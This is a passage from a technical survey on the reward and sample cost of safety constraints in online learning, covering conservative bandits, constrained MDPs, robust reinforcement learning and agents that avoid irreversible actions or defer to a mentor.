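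For long runs, Dallot, Emek and colleagues (2026) assumed in *Online Algorithms with Unreliable Guidance* that each piece of advice is bad with some fixed probability, independently of the others. Their rule follows each piece with a set probability and otherwise does what an ordinary algorithm would. They applied it to caching, where a computer decides which pages to drop from its fast memory. With room for 100 pages and a 50% chance of following each piece of advice, the expected ratio is at most 4 if all the advice is good and about 21 if all of it is bad, while the bound for the ordinary algorithm alone is about 10. The rule can be used without knowing how reliable the advice is. Real errors often come in clusters, though, and Dallot and colleagues list the independence assumption as a limitation of their model.

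A designer may also want something between the average and the worst case. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Angelopoulos, Dürr and Melidi, 2025) keeps a fixed cap and chooses among the rules that satisfy it by conditional value-at-risk, the average cost over a chosen share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. A share of 100% gives the ordinary expected cost, and shrinking the share towards zero gives the worst case within the forecast's range.

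For example, let B be 100 and the cap 3, which allows the skier to buy at any point between day 50 and day 200. Suppose there is a 95% chance of a 60-day season and a 5% chance of a 300-day one. Buying after 50 days costs 150 in either season. Buying after 100 days costs 60 in the short season and 200 in the long one, or 67 on average. Waiting until day 100 is therefore better on average, and it is also better over the worst 10% of outcomes, where it costs an average of 130. Buying on day 50 is better only for a skier who looks at less than about the worst 8% of outcomes. The cap of 3 holds even if the probabilities are wrong.

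## What does it cost never to fall far below a known baseline while learning?

In the problems so far, the forecast or advice came from outside. A system that learns by trial and error has to gather its own evidence, and it can lose a lot of reward doing so. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, describe a company that wants to test new versions of its web page but can never afford to let revenue fall more than 10% below its current level.

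In one model, a learner chooses between a default option and K new ones in each round, and sees only the noisy reward of its choice. Each option has a fixed mean reward between 0 and 1, and the learner knows the default's mean, μ₀. After every round t, the means of the options chosen so far must add up to at least (1 − α)μ₀t. With α = 0.1, the learner's expected total reward must always be at least 90% of what the default would have earned.

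The best option is at least as good as the default, so a learner that knew the best option could choose it every time without breaking the limit. Any alignment tax here therefore comes from not knowing which option is best.

### Saving and spending

Wu and colleagues track a budget, the amount by which the learner's total exceeds the required minimum. Each round of the default adds αμ₀ to the budget, and a round of a new option with mean μ changes it by μ − (1 − α)μ₀. With α = 0.1 and μ₀ = 0.5, a default round adds 0.05, and a round of an option that yields nothing subtracts 0.45. The learner therefore needs nine default rounds before it can safely try an option it knows nothing about.

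A simple plan is to play the default until the saved budget covers the worst-case regret of an ordinary bandit algorithm, then switch to that algorithm. With no limit to obey, an ordinary algorithm has a worst-case regret of order √(Kn) over n rounds. With K = 10 and a million rounds, √(Kn) is about 3,160, which takes about 63,000 rounds to save at 0.05 a round. If the best option earns 1, each of those rounds loses 0.5, for a total of about 31,600. Saving first thus multiplies the worst-case regret by a factor of order 1/(αμ₀).

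The better algorithm, Conservative UCB, saves only when it has to. In each round, it computes a range of plausible means for every option and picks the option with the highest upper end, as the standard UCB algorithm does. It then makes a pessimistic estimate of the budget, using the lower end of the range for every new option it has played and for the one it is about to play. If the estimate is not negative, it plays the new option, and otherwise it plays the default. Its regret is of order

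√(KnL) + KL/(αμ₀),

where L is a logarithmic factor. The first term is the usual regret of UCB, so the limit only adds to the regret instead of multiplying it.

To see why, let D be the gap between the best option and the default. A new option in the lower half of this gap, or below the default, is at least D/2 worse than the best. UCB drops it after at most about L/D² tries, which use up a budget of order L/D. An option in the upper half earns at least D/2 more than the default, so playing it soon refills the budget. Each new option therefore needs a budget of at most order L/D, which takes about L/(Dαμ₀) default rounds to build up. Each of those rounds earns D less than the best option would, so D cancels out and the total loss per new option is of order L/(αμ₀).

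### How much the limit must cost

Wu and colleagues also proved a lower bound. Suppose the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and that both μ₀ and 1 − μ₀ are at least

max{1/(2√α), √(e + 1/2)} × √(K/n).

Suppose also that, whatever the means of the new options, the learner's expected total after n rounds is at least (1 − α)μ₀n. Then for some set of means, its expected regret is at least

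max{K/((16e + 8)αμ₀), √(Kn)/√(16e + 8)}.

The first term comes from the safety limit, and the second applies even to a learner with no limit. With K = 10, α = 0.1, μ₀ = 0.5 and a million rounds, the terms are about 200 and 3,160 without their constant factors, and about 3.9 and 441 with them. Because the bound is the larger of the two terms, the theorem does not prove that a 10% limit adds any regret in this example. The safety term is larger only when α is below about 0.0009.

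| Share of the default's reward the learner must keep | Total shortfall allowed over a million rounds | Safety term | Ordinary term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50,000 | 3.9 | 441 |
| 99% | 5,000 | 39 | 441 |
| 99.9% | 500 | 388 | 441 |
| 99.99% | 50 | 3,884 | 441 |

The last row illustrates the proof, which compares two situations and repeats the comparison for each new option. In the first, all ten new options earn 0.45, which is 0.05 less than the default. In the second, one of them earns 0.55. To keep its regret below 3,884 in the second situation, the learner has to find that option and play it most of the time. It gets evidence about an option only by playing it, and with this much noise it needs more than 100 tries, on average, to tell 0.45 from 0.55 reliably enough. Any of the ten could be the good one, so it has to try each of them that often. If all ten are bad, 1,000 tries at a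 loss of 0.05 each use up the entire allowance of 50. A learner that stays within the allowance must therefore test some option too little, and it loses at least 3,884 when that option is the good one.

For a fixed α, the safety term does not grow with n, so the loss during learning becomes a smaller share of the total reward as the run gets longer. The term does grow if the limit is stricter on longer runs. For example, if α is 1/√n, the safety term is of order √n.

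The proof uses the limit only at the end of the run, so it doesn't show how much extra regret comes from obeying the limit in every round. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, an algorithm that had to meet the limit only at the end explored early and had low regret, but broke the limit in the first rounds. Conservative UCB performed nearly as well as ordinary UCB on long runs.

When an adversary can change the new options' rewards from round to round, their method has a larger added loss, of order K/(αμ₀)² up to logarithmic factors. In the example, that is 4,000 instead of 200. They left open whether a better method could reduce it.

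### Seeing what the other options would have earned

The lower bound depends on the learner seeing only the reward of its own choice. An investor, by contrast, can look up the return on every share, including those not in the portfolio. With this full feedback, the learner can study the alternatives while following the default. *Regret to the best vs. regret to the average* (Even-Dar, Kearns and colleagues, 2008) studies how to keep regret small relative to both the best option and a fixed mixture of options. Its algorithm gradually makes more aggressive updates as the options' results diverge. According to Wu and colleagues' summary of this literature, a learner with full feedback can have constant regret relative to a default with almost no increase in its regret relative to the best option.

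Koolen's *The Pareto Regret Frontier* (2013) gives the exact trade-off for two options with full feedback. Over a million rounds, the learner can limit its regret to about 400 relative to each option. Koolen's formula for long runs implies that it can instead limit its regret to 1 relative to the default, if it accepts about 2,700 relative to the other option. That is nearly seven times as much, but less than 0.3% of the largest possible loss of a million. But if the learner must have exactly zero regret relative to the default, it can never put any weight on the other option, and its regret relative to that option can reach the full million.

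With partial feedback, regret relative to the other options rises much faster as the guarantee for the default tightens. Lattimore (2015) proved in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* that if a learner's worst-case regret relative to one of K options is at most B over n rounds, its worst-case regret relative to some other option is at least of order nK/B. Ignoring constant factors, a learner that treats ten options equally over a million rounds can keep its worst-case regret relative to each at about 3,160. Reducing that figure to 100 for the default raises it to about 100,000 for some other option. If worst-case regret relative to the default stays constant as the run gets longer, worst-case regret relative to every other option grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

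Lattimore's theorem also explains the form of the conservative-bandit bound. A learner that keeps at least a 1 − α share of the default's reward has regret of at most αμ₀n relative to the default. Setting B = αμ₀n turns nK/B into K/(αμ₀). Wu and colleagues' result is slightly stronger because it holds even if the learner knows μ₀.

Earlier algorithms for full feedback that protected the baseline did not learn as fast as possible when one option was consistently better than the rest. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) introduced COMPASS-Hedge, which combines three guarantees without knowing the environment or the length of the run in advance. For A options over T rounds, its regret relative to the baseline is of order log²T. Its regret relative to the best option is of order √(T log A) × log²T if an adversary sets the losses, and (log A ×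 log²T)/Δ if the losses are random and the best option beats the next best by Δ on average.

COMPASS-Hedge mixes the baseline with an ordinary learning algorithm, starting close to the baseline. It keeps an estimate of the baseline's accumulated regret, and when the observed regret passes that estimate, it doubles the estimate and moves further from the baseline. The logarithmic factors matter on runs of moderate length, since log²T is about 190 for a million rounds. If the adversary reacts to the learner, the proof also needs a limit on how much those reactions can change the losses.

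### Stricter promises

Conservative UCB's limit applies to mean rewards and holds with high probability. A company with debts to pay may need a limit that applies to the money it actually receives and is certain to hold. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2021) gives a method that guarantees this when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the default pays a known, fixed amount. The method can be added to any standard bandit algorithm. Before each round, it checks whether the total received so far would still satisfy the limit if the next reward were zero. If so, it lets the standard algorithm choose, and otherwise it plays the default. The expected reward lost by adding the limit does not depend on the length of the run. In this case, certainty requires no more lost reward than high probability does, because the learner can count the money it has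 already received instead of relying on pessimistic estimates.

A limit on the running total still allows some very bad rounds if earlier rounds did well enough to offset them. In a clinical trial, good results for earlier patients don't justify a bad treatment for the next one. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) requires the expected reward of every choice to be at least 1 − α times the baseline's. The learner can't use earlier gains to offset a bad choice, so it has to explore within the margin allowed in each round.

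This is possible in their problem because the actions are points in a continuous space and the reward is a linear function of the action. When the learner does not yet know enough, it plays the baseline action with a small random change. With α = 0.1, a baseline reward of 0.5 and reward weights of length at most 1, it can combine about 97% of the baseline action with 3% of a random direction. The reward then never falls below 0.45, and the learner still finds out how reward depends on the action. Regret remains of order √T up to logarithmic factors, as it is without the limit. The learner needs these cautious actions only about log T times, though the bound on their number grows as 1/α⁴.

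With K unrelated options, the learner cannot explore by making small changes to the baseline. Any untried option might earn nothing, so requiring a minimum mean reward for every choice would rule out trying it. The learner could explore only if it chose at random and the minimum applied to the mean reward averaged over that random choice, for instance by trying a new option with probability at most α.

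### When actions change the situation

In a bandit problem, a learner that returns to the default earns the default's usual reward at once. This is not true of reinforcement learning in general, where actions affect the system's later state. A shop manager who experiments with orders may empty the shelves, and going back to the old ordering rule does not refill them at once. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) extends the budget method to this setting.

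The limit applies to the gap between the expected total reward of the sequence of policies the learner has used and the baseline's expected total from the same starting state. A limit on the rewards actually received is impossible to guarantee here, because even the best policy can fall behind the baseline through bad luck. Before trying a new policy, the algorithm makes a pessimistic estimate of the learner's expected total, including the reward lost while the system moves from one policy's usual states to another's. If the estimate is too low, the algorithm runs the baseline.

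Total regret is of order √T, the same as without the limit. But the algorithm may have to run the baseline for a number of steps of order √T, so the bound on the performance lost to caution grows with the length of the run. The analysis also assumes that every policy eventually reaches every state, which rules out permanent damage, and the bound gets worse as the longest expected travel time between two states increases. Garcelon and colleagues left open whether these features are unavoidable, so they may come from the method rather than the problem. If the system returns to the same starting state after every episode, the problem again resembles a bandit problem, and the number of baseline episodes grows only logarithmically.

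### Learning from comparisons

Developers often train language models on people's choices between two answers, which show which answer is better but not how good either one is. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, October 2026) extended the baseline limit to this kind of feedback. The paper scores each item by its probability of beating the best item. The learner shows a user two items each round, and the better items' total score must stay above 1 − α times the baseline's total.

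The older methods do not carry over directly to learning from comparisons. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so a learner that tries to estimate absolute rewards may remain uncertain however much data it collects. Deb and colleagues gave an example in which an older safety test makes regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The usual fallback of using only the baseline also fails, because comparing the baseline with itself gives a random result and no information. Their algorithm instead compares the baseline with whichever item would be most informative. Any pair that includes the baseline satisfies the limit, so the learner can keep learning while it falls back.

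When an item's value is a linear function of d features, the safety constraint adds regret of order d²/α², times factors that depend on the baseline and the range of values but not on the number of rounds. In a simulation with α = 0.05 and 10,000 rounds, an unconstrained learner's total fell to 84% of the baseline's and stayed below the 95% limit for about the first 100 rounds. The conservative learner's total never fell below 99%, but its regret was 1.39 times as high. In a second simulation, with more complicated preferences and a stricter limit, its regret was 2.69 times as high. Deb and colleagues tuned both learners beyond what the theory covers, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the safety seen in these simulations. The limit also permits one poor item in every pair. No lower bound is known for this problem, so a better method might reduce the added regret.

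All of these methods need a baseline already known to be acceptable. Wu and colleagues showed that a learner can estimate the baseline's mean reward while learning, with regret of the same order as when that mean is known, but it must still know from the start that the baseline is safe. A learner that does not know where the safety limit lies may have no safe baseline to fall back on.

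## What does it cost to obey an unknown safety limit?

In conservative bandits, the learner protects the same reward that it is trying to increase, but many safety limits apply to a separate quantity. A drug may relieve a symptom and still cause too many side effects, so a doctor who tries new doses has to learn about both. The doctor usually knows the limit, such as side effects in at most 5% of patients, but not which doses stay within it.

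*Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) studies a version of this problem called a linear bandit. Each action is a list of d numbers, such as the doses of d drugs. Its mean reward and mean cost lie between 0 and 1, and each is a weighted sum of those numbers with unknown weights. After each round, the learner sees a noisy reward and a noisy cost. With high probability, the mean cost of its action must be at most τ in every round. At the start, the learner knows one safe action, which has reward r₀ and a cost c₀ below τ.

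### How the margin affects regret

Pacchiano and colleagues proved that every algorithm that obeys the limit has, on some instance, a regret of at least

max{d√T/(8e²), (1 − r₀)/(21(τ − c₀)²)},

provided that the number of rounds T is large enough. The first term applies even without a limit. The second comes from the limit, and it grows as the margin τ − c₀ shrinks.

Suppose the safe action earns 0.5. Then (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀)² is 50 for a margin τ − c₀ of 0.1 and 5,000 for a margin of 0.01. Dividing by 21 gives a safety term of about 2.4 in the first case and 238 in the second. With d = 10 and a million rounds, the ordinary term is about 169, so the limit raises the bound only for the smaller margin. For a fixed margin, the safety term doesn't grow with the number of rounds, T, so it is a loss incurred while learning. But if the margin is only of order 1/√T, regret must grow in proportion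 to T.

The proof compares two situations that differ only in the cost of one option. The learner can mix options as long as the mean cost of the mixture stays within the limit. Let the limit be 0.5 and the margin 0.1. The safe option earns 0.5 at a cost of 0.4, and a second option earns 1 at a cost of 0.7. A third option earns about 0.71, at a cost of 0.7 in one situation and 0.4 in the other. If its cost is 0.7, the best mixture is two thirds of the safe option and one third of the second, which earns 0.667. If its cost is 0.4, the best mixture is two thirds of the third option and one third of the second, which earns about 0.81.

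The learner can find out only by trying the third option. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the learner needs at least about 11 tries to do well in both situations. If the third option has the higher cost, each try loses about 0.29, because the second option earns that much more at the same cost. With a margin of 0.01, the two possible costs differ by 0.03, and the learner needs about 1,100 tries.

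In the same example, the learner loses reward both by having to learn the limit and by having to obey it. With no limit, it could earn 1 per round from the second option. If the third option is expensive, even a learner that already knows everything earns only 0.667 per round while obeying the limit, a loss of about 333,000 over a million rounds. The proven minimum loss from learning is at most a few hundred. Regret doesn't include the larger loss, which continues for as long as the limit applies.

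Pacchiano and colleagues also gave an algorithm that is optimistic about rewards but only considers actions whose pessimistic cost estimates are within the limit, as Conservative UCB does. If the best action looks too risky, the learner can still move part of the way towards it from the safe action, provided the actions in between are available. If the margin is m and the pessimistic estimate exceeds the true cost by u, the learner can go at least m/(m + u) of the way. With u = 0.02, that is 83% for a margin of 0.1 and 33% for a margin of 0.01.

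The algorithm's regret is at most of order (1 + (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀)) × d√T, up to logarithmic factors. In the example, the factor in front of d√T is 6 for the larger margin and 51 for the smaller one. This factor multiplies the ordinary regret in the upper bound, whereas the lower bound is a minimum that does not grow with T. Nobody has closed the gap between the two bounds, so the safety limit may add much less regret on long runs than the upper bound allows.

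An earlier method gives an even weaker guarantee in some cases. In *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019) considered a learner that cannot directly observe how close its actions come to the safety limit and must infer this from their losses. Their algorithm tries random actions from a small set that is certain to be safe, then gradually expands the set. Over T rounds, its regret bound is of order √T if the best safe action lies a known distance inside the limit, but T^(2/3) if it lies exactly on the limit. For a million rounds, these are 1,000 and 10,000, ignoring other factors. Amani and colleagues proved only upper bounds, so a better method might avoid the larger figure.

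### Limits that nobody can locate exactly

The best safe action often lies on the limit, because more reward usually means more risk. *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* (Gangrade, Chen and Saligrama, 2024) studies actions that must satisfy several unknown linear limits at once. Together, the limits enclose a polytope, a region with flat sides, and the best action is at one of its corners. If the learner knows the region and one corner is clearly better than the others, regret grows only logarithmically. Gangrade et al. proved that if the limits are unknown, regret or safety violations of order √T can be unavoidable even when one corner is clearly best.

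A problem with a single dose shows why. The learner chooses a dose x between 0 and 1 and earns x. The mean side effect is either x or 0.99x and must not exceed 0.5, so the largest safe dose is either 0.5 or about 0.505. The only other corner of the safe range is a dose of zero, which earns nothing, so the problem looks easy.

If the noise in the side effects has a standard deviation of 1, 10,000 measurements cannot reliably tell the two cases apart (the total variation distance is at most 0.5). A dose above 0.5 breaks the limit in the first case, and a dose below 0.505 loses reward in the second. For any dose, the violation in the first case and the lost reward in the second add up to at least 0.005 per round. By the formula for two-instance arguments, the total over all rounds is at least 12.5 in one of the two cases. With a million rounds and possible side effects of x and 0.999x, the same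 calculation gives 125, so the total grows with the square root of the number of rounds.

A learner can choose, to some extent, between regret and violations of the safety limit. Gangrade and colleagues gave a method that uses optimistic estimates of both safety and reward. Over T rounds, its regret is only of order log²T, but its violations are of order √T. A learner that must never cross the limit has to give up reward instead.

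### Small violations or none

The standard model of a system that makes a sequence of decisions, each affecting the situation for the next, is a constrained Markov decision process with S states and A actions. Each action earns a reward and a safety score, both between 0 and 1, and moves the system to a random next state. The weight on rewards and scores shrinks by a factor γ with every step, so neither total can exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total safety score is at least b. The safety margin ζ, or Slater constant, is the amount by which the safest policy's expected total safety score exceeds b.

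Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, give the learner a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. They ask how many samples it needs to find a policy whose reward is within ε of the best allowed. Under relaxed feasibility, the policy's safety score may fall short of b by up to ε. Under strict feasibility, it may not fall short at all. Up to logarithmic factors, the answers are

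relaxed: SA/((1 − γ)³ε²)

strict: SA/((1 − γ)⁵ζ²ε²).

The relaxed figure is the same as for a problem with no safety limit. The strict figure is larger by a factor of 1/((1 − γ)²ζ²). Vaswani and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid this factor in the worst case when γ is close to 1 and ε is small. For γ = 0.9, the formula gives a factor of 1 at the largest possible margin, ζ = 10. The factor is 100 at a margin of 1 and 10,000 at a margin of 0.1.

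A simple way to get strict feasibility is to run a relaxed method with a slightly higher target. If the method can fall short by ε′, setting the target to b + ε′ guarantees at least b. The higher target reduces the best achievable reward by at most ε′/((1 − γ)ζ). This is because replacing the best policy for the old target with the safest policy in a fraction ε′/ζ of runs brings the average score to at least b + ε′, and each replaced run loses at most 1/(1 − γ) in reward. To keep the loss near ε, ε′ must be smaller than ε by a factor of (1 − γ)ζ. The number of samples grows as 1/ε′², which gives the strict formula. The lower bound shows that no other method can do much better in the worst case.

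### Why strict feasibility needs more samples

Vaswani and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an example that has two options. The first earns 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ = 0.9, but its safety score is ζ below the target. The second earns nothing, and its score is ζ above the target. The best allowed policy chooses each option half the time and earns 5.

Now suppose the learner underestimates the second option's score by 0.1. If ζ = 1, it has to choose that option about 53% of the time to meet the target according to its estimates, and it loses about 0.26. If ζ = 0.1, the same error makes the second option appear to be exactly on target, so the learner has to choose it every time and earns nothing. More samples would remove these losses, but the best allowed policy would still earn 5 less than always choosing the first option. The sample bounds cover only the samples needed for learning,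 so they don't include this loss from the safety limit itself.

The full proof builds this choice into a larger system. A branching path leads to S + 1 places. At each one, the policy can enter a rewarding state, whose total safety score is somewhat below b, or a state that earns nothing and scores well above b. The action the policy takes in the rewarding state affects how long the system stays there. One place is the reference. In the first version of the system, every action at the other S places keeps the system in the rewarding state for slightly less time than the reference does. In each alternative version, exactly one of these SA state-action pairs keeps it there slightly longer.

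The extra time adds only about ε(1 − γ)ζ in reward, so an unconstrained learner could ignore it. But the extra time also raises the safety score, which lets the policy enter the rewarding state more often and adds reward of order ε. The constrained learner therefore has to test all SA pairs precisely enough to detect a difference that would not matter without the limit.

The extra factor also appears without discounting. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) studies the long-run average reward per step. Under a condition on how much the rewards and scores vary, its algorithm needs on the order of SA(B + H)/ε² samples for relaxed feasibility and SA(B + H)/(ζ²ε²) for strict feasibility. B bounds the expected time until the system settles into states that it keeps revisiting, and H bounds how much the starting state can affect total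 reward or safety over the long run. The margin is now an average per step, so a margin of 0.1 again means 100 times as many samples.

Wei and colleagues proved that the factor 1/ζ² is unavoidable. Their lower bound for the part that depends on H covers all algorithms, but the one for the part that depends on B covers only algorithms that sample every state-action pair equally often. An algorithm that samples more selectively might reduce the part that depends on B.

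Enforcing several limits at once may require even more samples. In *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025), Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos gave an algorithm whose sample bound grows linearly with the number of limits under relaxed feasibility and cubically under strict feasibility. Going from one limit to five multiplies the first bound by 5 and the second by 125. Without a matching lower bound, the cubic growth may come from the method rather than the problem itself.

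### Learning without a simulator

A simulator can show what happens in a dangerous state without causing harm, but a robot learning in the real world has to reach a state before it can learn about it. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) analyses learners that collect data the second way, in episodes of L steps. Up to logarithmic factors, its algorithm needs on the order of SAL³/ε² episodes for relaxed feasibility and SAL⁵/(ζ²ε²) for strict feasibility.

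The relaxed figure again matches the best possible result without a safety limit. The strict figure matches Vaswani and colleagues' lower bound, converted to episodes, so losing the simulator adds little to the number of samples required. The bound still applies without a simulator because a learner with one could use it to imitate episodes, so learning online cannot require fewer samples.

However, Liu and colleagues guarantee strict feasibility only for the policy the algorithm returns at the end. Earlier episodes may break the limit. This would not matter in a simulator, but a real robot could injure someone during those episodes.

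A learner can also stay safe during training if it starts from a policy known to be strictly safe. *DOPE* (Bura et al., 2022) uses this policy until it has enough data to find another whose cost is within the limit even on a pessimistic estimate. With high probability, every policy used in training then has an expected cost within the limit.

Liu and colleagues give the regret of this method over K episodes as √(S²AL⁶K)/(b − c⁰), up to logarithmic factors, where b is now an upper limit on cost and c⁰ is the safe policy's cost. The corresponding lower bound with no limit is √(SAL³K). With 20 states, episodes of 10 steps and a margin b − c⁰ of 1, the first is about 140 times the second, ignoring constants. Liu and colleagues attribute part of this gap to loose steps in the analysis, so the actual regret of safe training may be considerably lower. The method also benefits from a fresh start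 in every episode, which a system that can do irreversible harm would not have.

### When an adversary sets the costs

The results so far assume that safe actions stay safe, so a learner can eventually find them. In *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009) allowed an adversary to change the rewards and costs in every round. The learner must keep its long-run average cost below a limit. The benchmark is the highest reward that a fixed mixture of actions, chosen in hindsight, could have earned while meeting the limit. They proved that, in general, no learner can reach this benchmark, even in the long run.

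Suppose a bold action always earns 1, a cautious action earns nothing and costs nothing, and the average cost must not exceed 0.5. The bold action costs 1 in each of the first 500,000 rounds and nothing in each of the next 500,000. Because the run could end after the first 500,000 rounds, the learner can choose the bold action in at most half of them. Even if it chooses the bold action in every later round, it earns only 750,000 in total. Choosing the bold action in all million rounds would have earned a million and met the limit, since the average cost would have been 0.5.

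The learner loses a quarter of the possible reward, no matter how long the run is. Seeing each round's costs before choosing would not help, because the loss comes from not knowing the later costs. The learner also could not exceed the limit early and rely on lower costs later, since the adversary could keep costs high. The loss requires both the limit and an unpredictable future. Without the limit, the learner could choose the bold action every time and lose nothing.

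Mannor and colleagues also found the best possible guarantee when there is a single limit. Both the guarantee and the benchmark are functions of how often the adversary made each choice, and the guarantee is the largest convex function that never exceeds the benchmark. In the example, it is a straight line that falls from 1, when the bold action is always free, to 0.5, when it always costs 1. Halfway along, it equals 0.75, which is what the learner earned.

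### When the environment may differ from the simulator

A developer might train a robot in a simulator and want it to perform well on real floors, which may be more slippery. Distributionally robust reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the best worst-case reward over a set of environments close to the simulated one. Shi and colleagues (2023) found in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* that finding this policy can take fewer or more samples than ordinary reinforcement learning, depending on how the developer defines the set.

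One option is to include every environment whose transition probabilities are within a total variation distance σ of the simulator's. The number of samples needed is then of order

SA/((1 − γ)² max{1 − γ, σ} ε²),

up to logarithmic factors. With γ = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, this is a fifth of the ordinary number. The worst environment in the set can redirect up to half of the probability to the worst state at every step. The advantage of being in a good state therefore lasts only about two steps, instead of ten. States then differ less in value, so the learner needs fewer samples to compare policies.

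The developer could instead use the chi-squared divergence, which measures each change relative to the outcome's original probability. Within a divergence of 1, the worst environment can raise the probability of an outcome from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. The learner then has to estimate the probabilities of events that almost never appear in its data. With the divergence fixed at 1, the number of samples it needs grows as 1/(1 − γ)⁴, compared with 1/(1 − γ)³ for ordinary learning.

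These figures also leave out the reward that may be lost by choosing a robust policy. Suppose one policy earns 10 in the simulator but 2 in the worst environment, while another earns 7 and 5. A developer who wants the highest worst-case reward has to choose the second. If the real floors match the simulator, the robot earns 3 less than it would have with the first policy, and more simulator data would not change that.

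## What does it cost to avoid mistakes that cannot be undone?

Suppose a machine has two buttons, and the first press is final. One button earns 1 in every later round and the other loses 1. Nothing about the buttons shows which is which. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls a choice like this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

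The learner can also press neither button, which earns and loses nothing. Until it presses one, it sees the same thing whichever button is bad, so its probability a of pressing the left button and its probability b of pressing the right one are the same in both cases. If the left button is bad, the chance of disaster is a and the chance of finding the reward is b. If the right button is bad, the two chances swap.

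A learner that must keep the chance of disaster at or below 1% in both cases therefore needs both a and b to be at most 1%, so its chance of finding the reward is also at most 1%. If it must be certain to avoid disaster, it can never press a button. Waiting longer or computing more doesn't reduce this loss, because neither reveals anything about the buttons. A learner that knew which button was good would lose nothing by staying safe.

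### Why standard guarantees assume recovery

Most learning algorithms try every option. This works only if later gains can make up for early losses, so the damage from each try must be limited. Bounded rewards limit it in bandit problems. In reinforcement learning, it is limited if the agent is reset or can return from every state.

Conservative UCB, for example, could accumulate enough reward to offset a risky try because the loss from any one try had a known limit. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) removes that limit. Its learner sees an input and either abstains, which earns 0, or commits to an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. In one of the paper's examples, the loss grows with the input's distance from familiar cases, and the average distance is infinite. A learner that always commits in the first round, as many algorithms do to try everything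 once, then has infinite expected regret from that round alone, which no amount of accumulated reward could offset.

Other guarantees compare the learner only with the best policy from its current position. By that standard, a learner that has pressed the bad button is behaving optimally, because nothing it does afterward makes a difference.

### Agents that have to try everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows that even this forgiving standard is dangerous. It studies "strongly asymptotically optimal" agents, whose expected future reward, in every environment with computable probabilities, approaches the best achievable from wherever they then are. The paper proves that, with probability 1, any given event either happens to such an agent or becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent stops getting recognizable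 opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. The paper calls the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of ability before it could no longer destroy itself.

The proof compares two environments. In the first, the agent tries a dangerous plan 100 times and then never again, although opportunities keep coming up. The second is identical until the 101st try, but gives the maximum reward forever after it. The agent never makes that try, so it can't tell the two environments apart, and in the second it never gets that reward. An agent that must become optimal in every computable environment therefore has to keep trying. If each try has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of survival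 is below 0.7% after 500 tries and shrinks towards zero as the tries continue.

The theorem assumes that no course of action in the real environment leads to near-maximal reward forever. If one did, the agent could find it and stop exploring. But the proof depends mainly on requiring the agent to be optimal in every computable environment, however far-fetched. An agent that weighs environments by their probability can decide that exploring again is not worth it.

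Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one action always earns 0.5 per round, while another earns nothing until some unknown round and 1 per round from then on. The agent starts with a 50% belief that the second action will never pay off. After a failed try in round 100, that belief rises to 102/103. With their discount rate, another try is worth at most about 0.455 per round, compared with 0.5 for the known action, so the agent should stop trying. If the second action starts paying off in round 200, an agent that has stopped trying it loses half of the possible reward from then on.

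### Assuming the worst about anything new

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that gives up optimality for safety. The agent assigns a probability to each of many models of the world and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches β. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case reward across those models. Since this discourages trying anything new, the agent can hand a decision to a mentor, who may be a person or a program known to be safe. It does so when the mentor might do much better than the agent's own worst case, or when every plan has a worst-case reward of zero.

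Take some event E that has never happened. One possible model matches the real world until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Nothing the agent has seen can rule this model out. As long as the model is among those the agent considers, any plan that causes E next has a worst case of zero, so the agent either chooses another plan or defers. The chance that the agent itself ever causes E for the first time is at most

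(1 − β)/w,

where w is the probability that the agent gave this model at the start. If w is one in a million, β must be at least 0.99999999 to keep that chance below 1%. The designers do not have to define E, or even think of it, but its definition must be simple enough for the agent's models to include it.

In the limit, the agent earns at least as much as the mentor would, and the probability that it defers approaches zero. If the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and one that earns 0.5, the agent learns to favour the first and so earns more than the mentor. But it may never try an unprecedented action that would have earned far more.

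The results assume that the agent's models include both the real world and the mentor's policy, and that actual rewards stay above some fixed positive level. They give no upper bound on how long learning takes or how often the agent defers to the mentor while learning. Cohen and Hutter's agent is computationally feasible only with very simple sets of models.

### How often must the agent ask?

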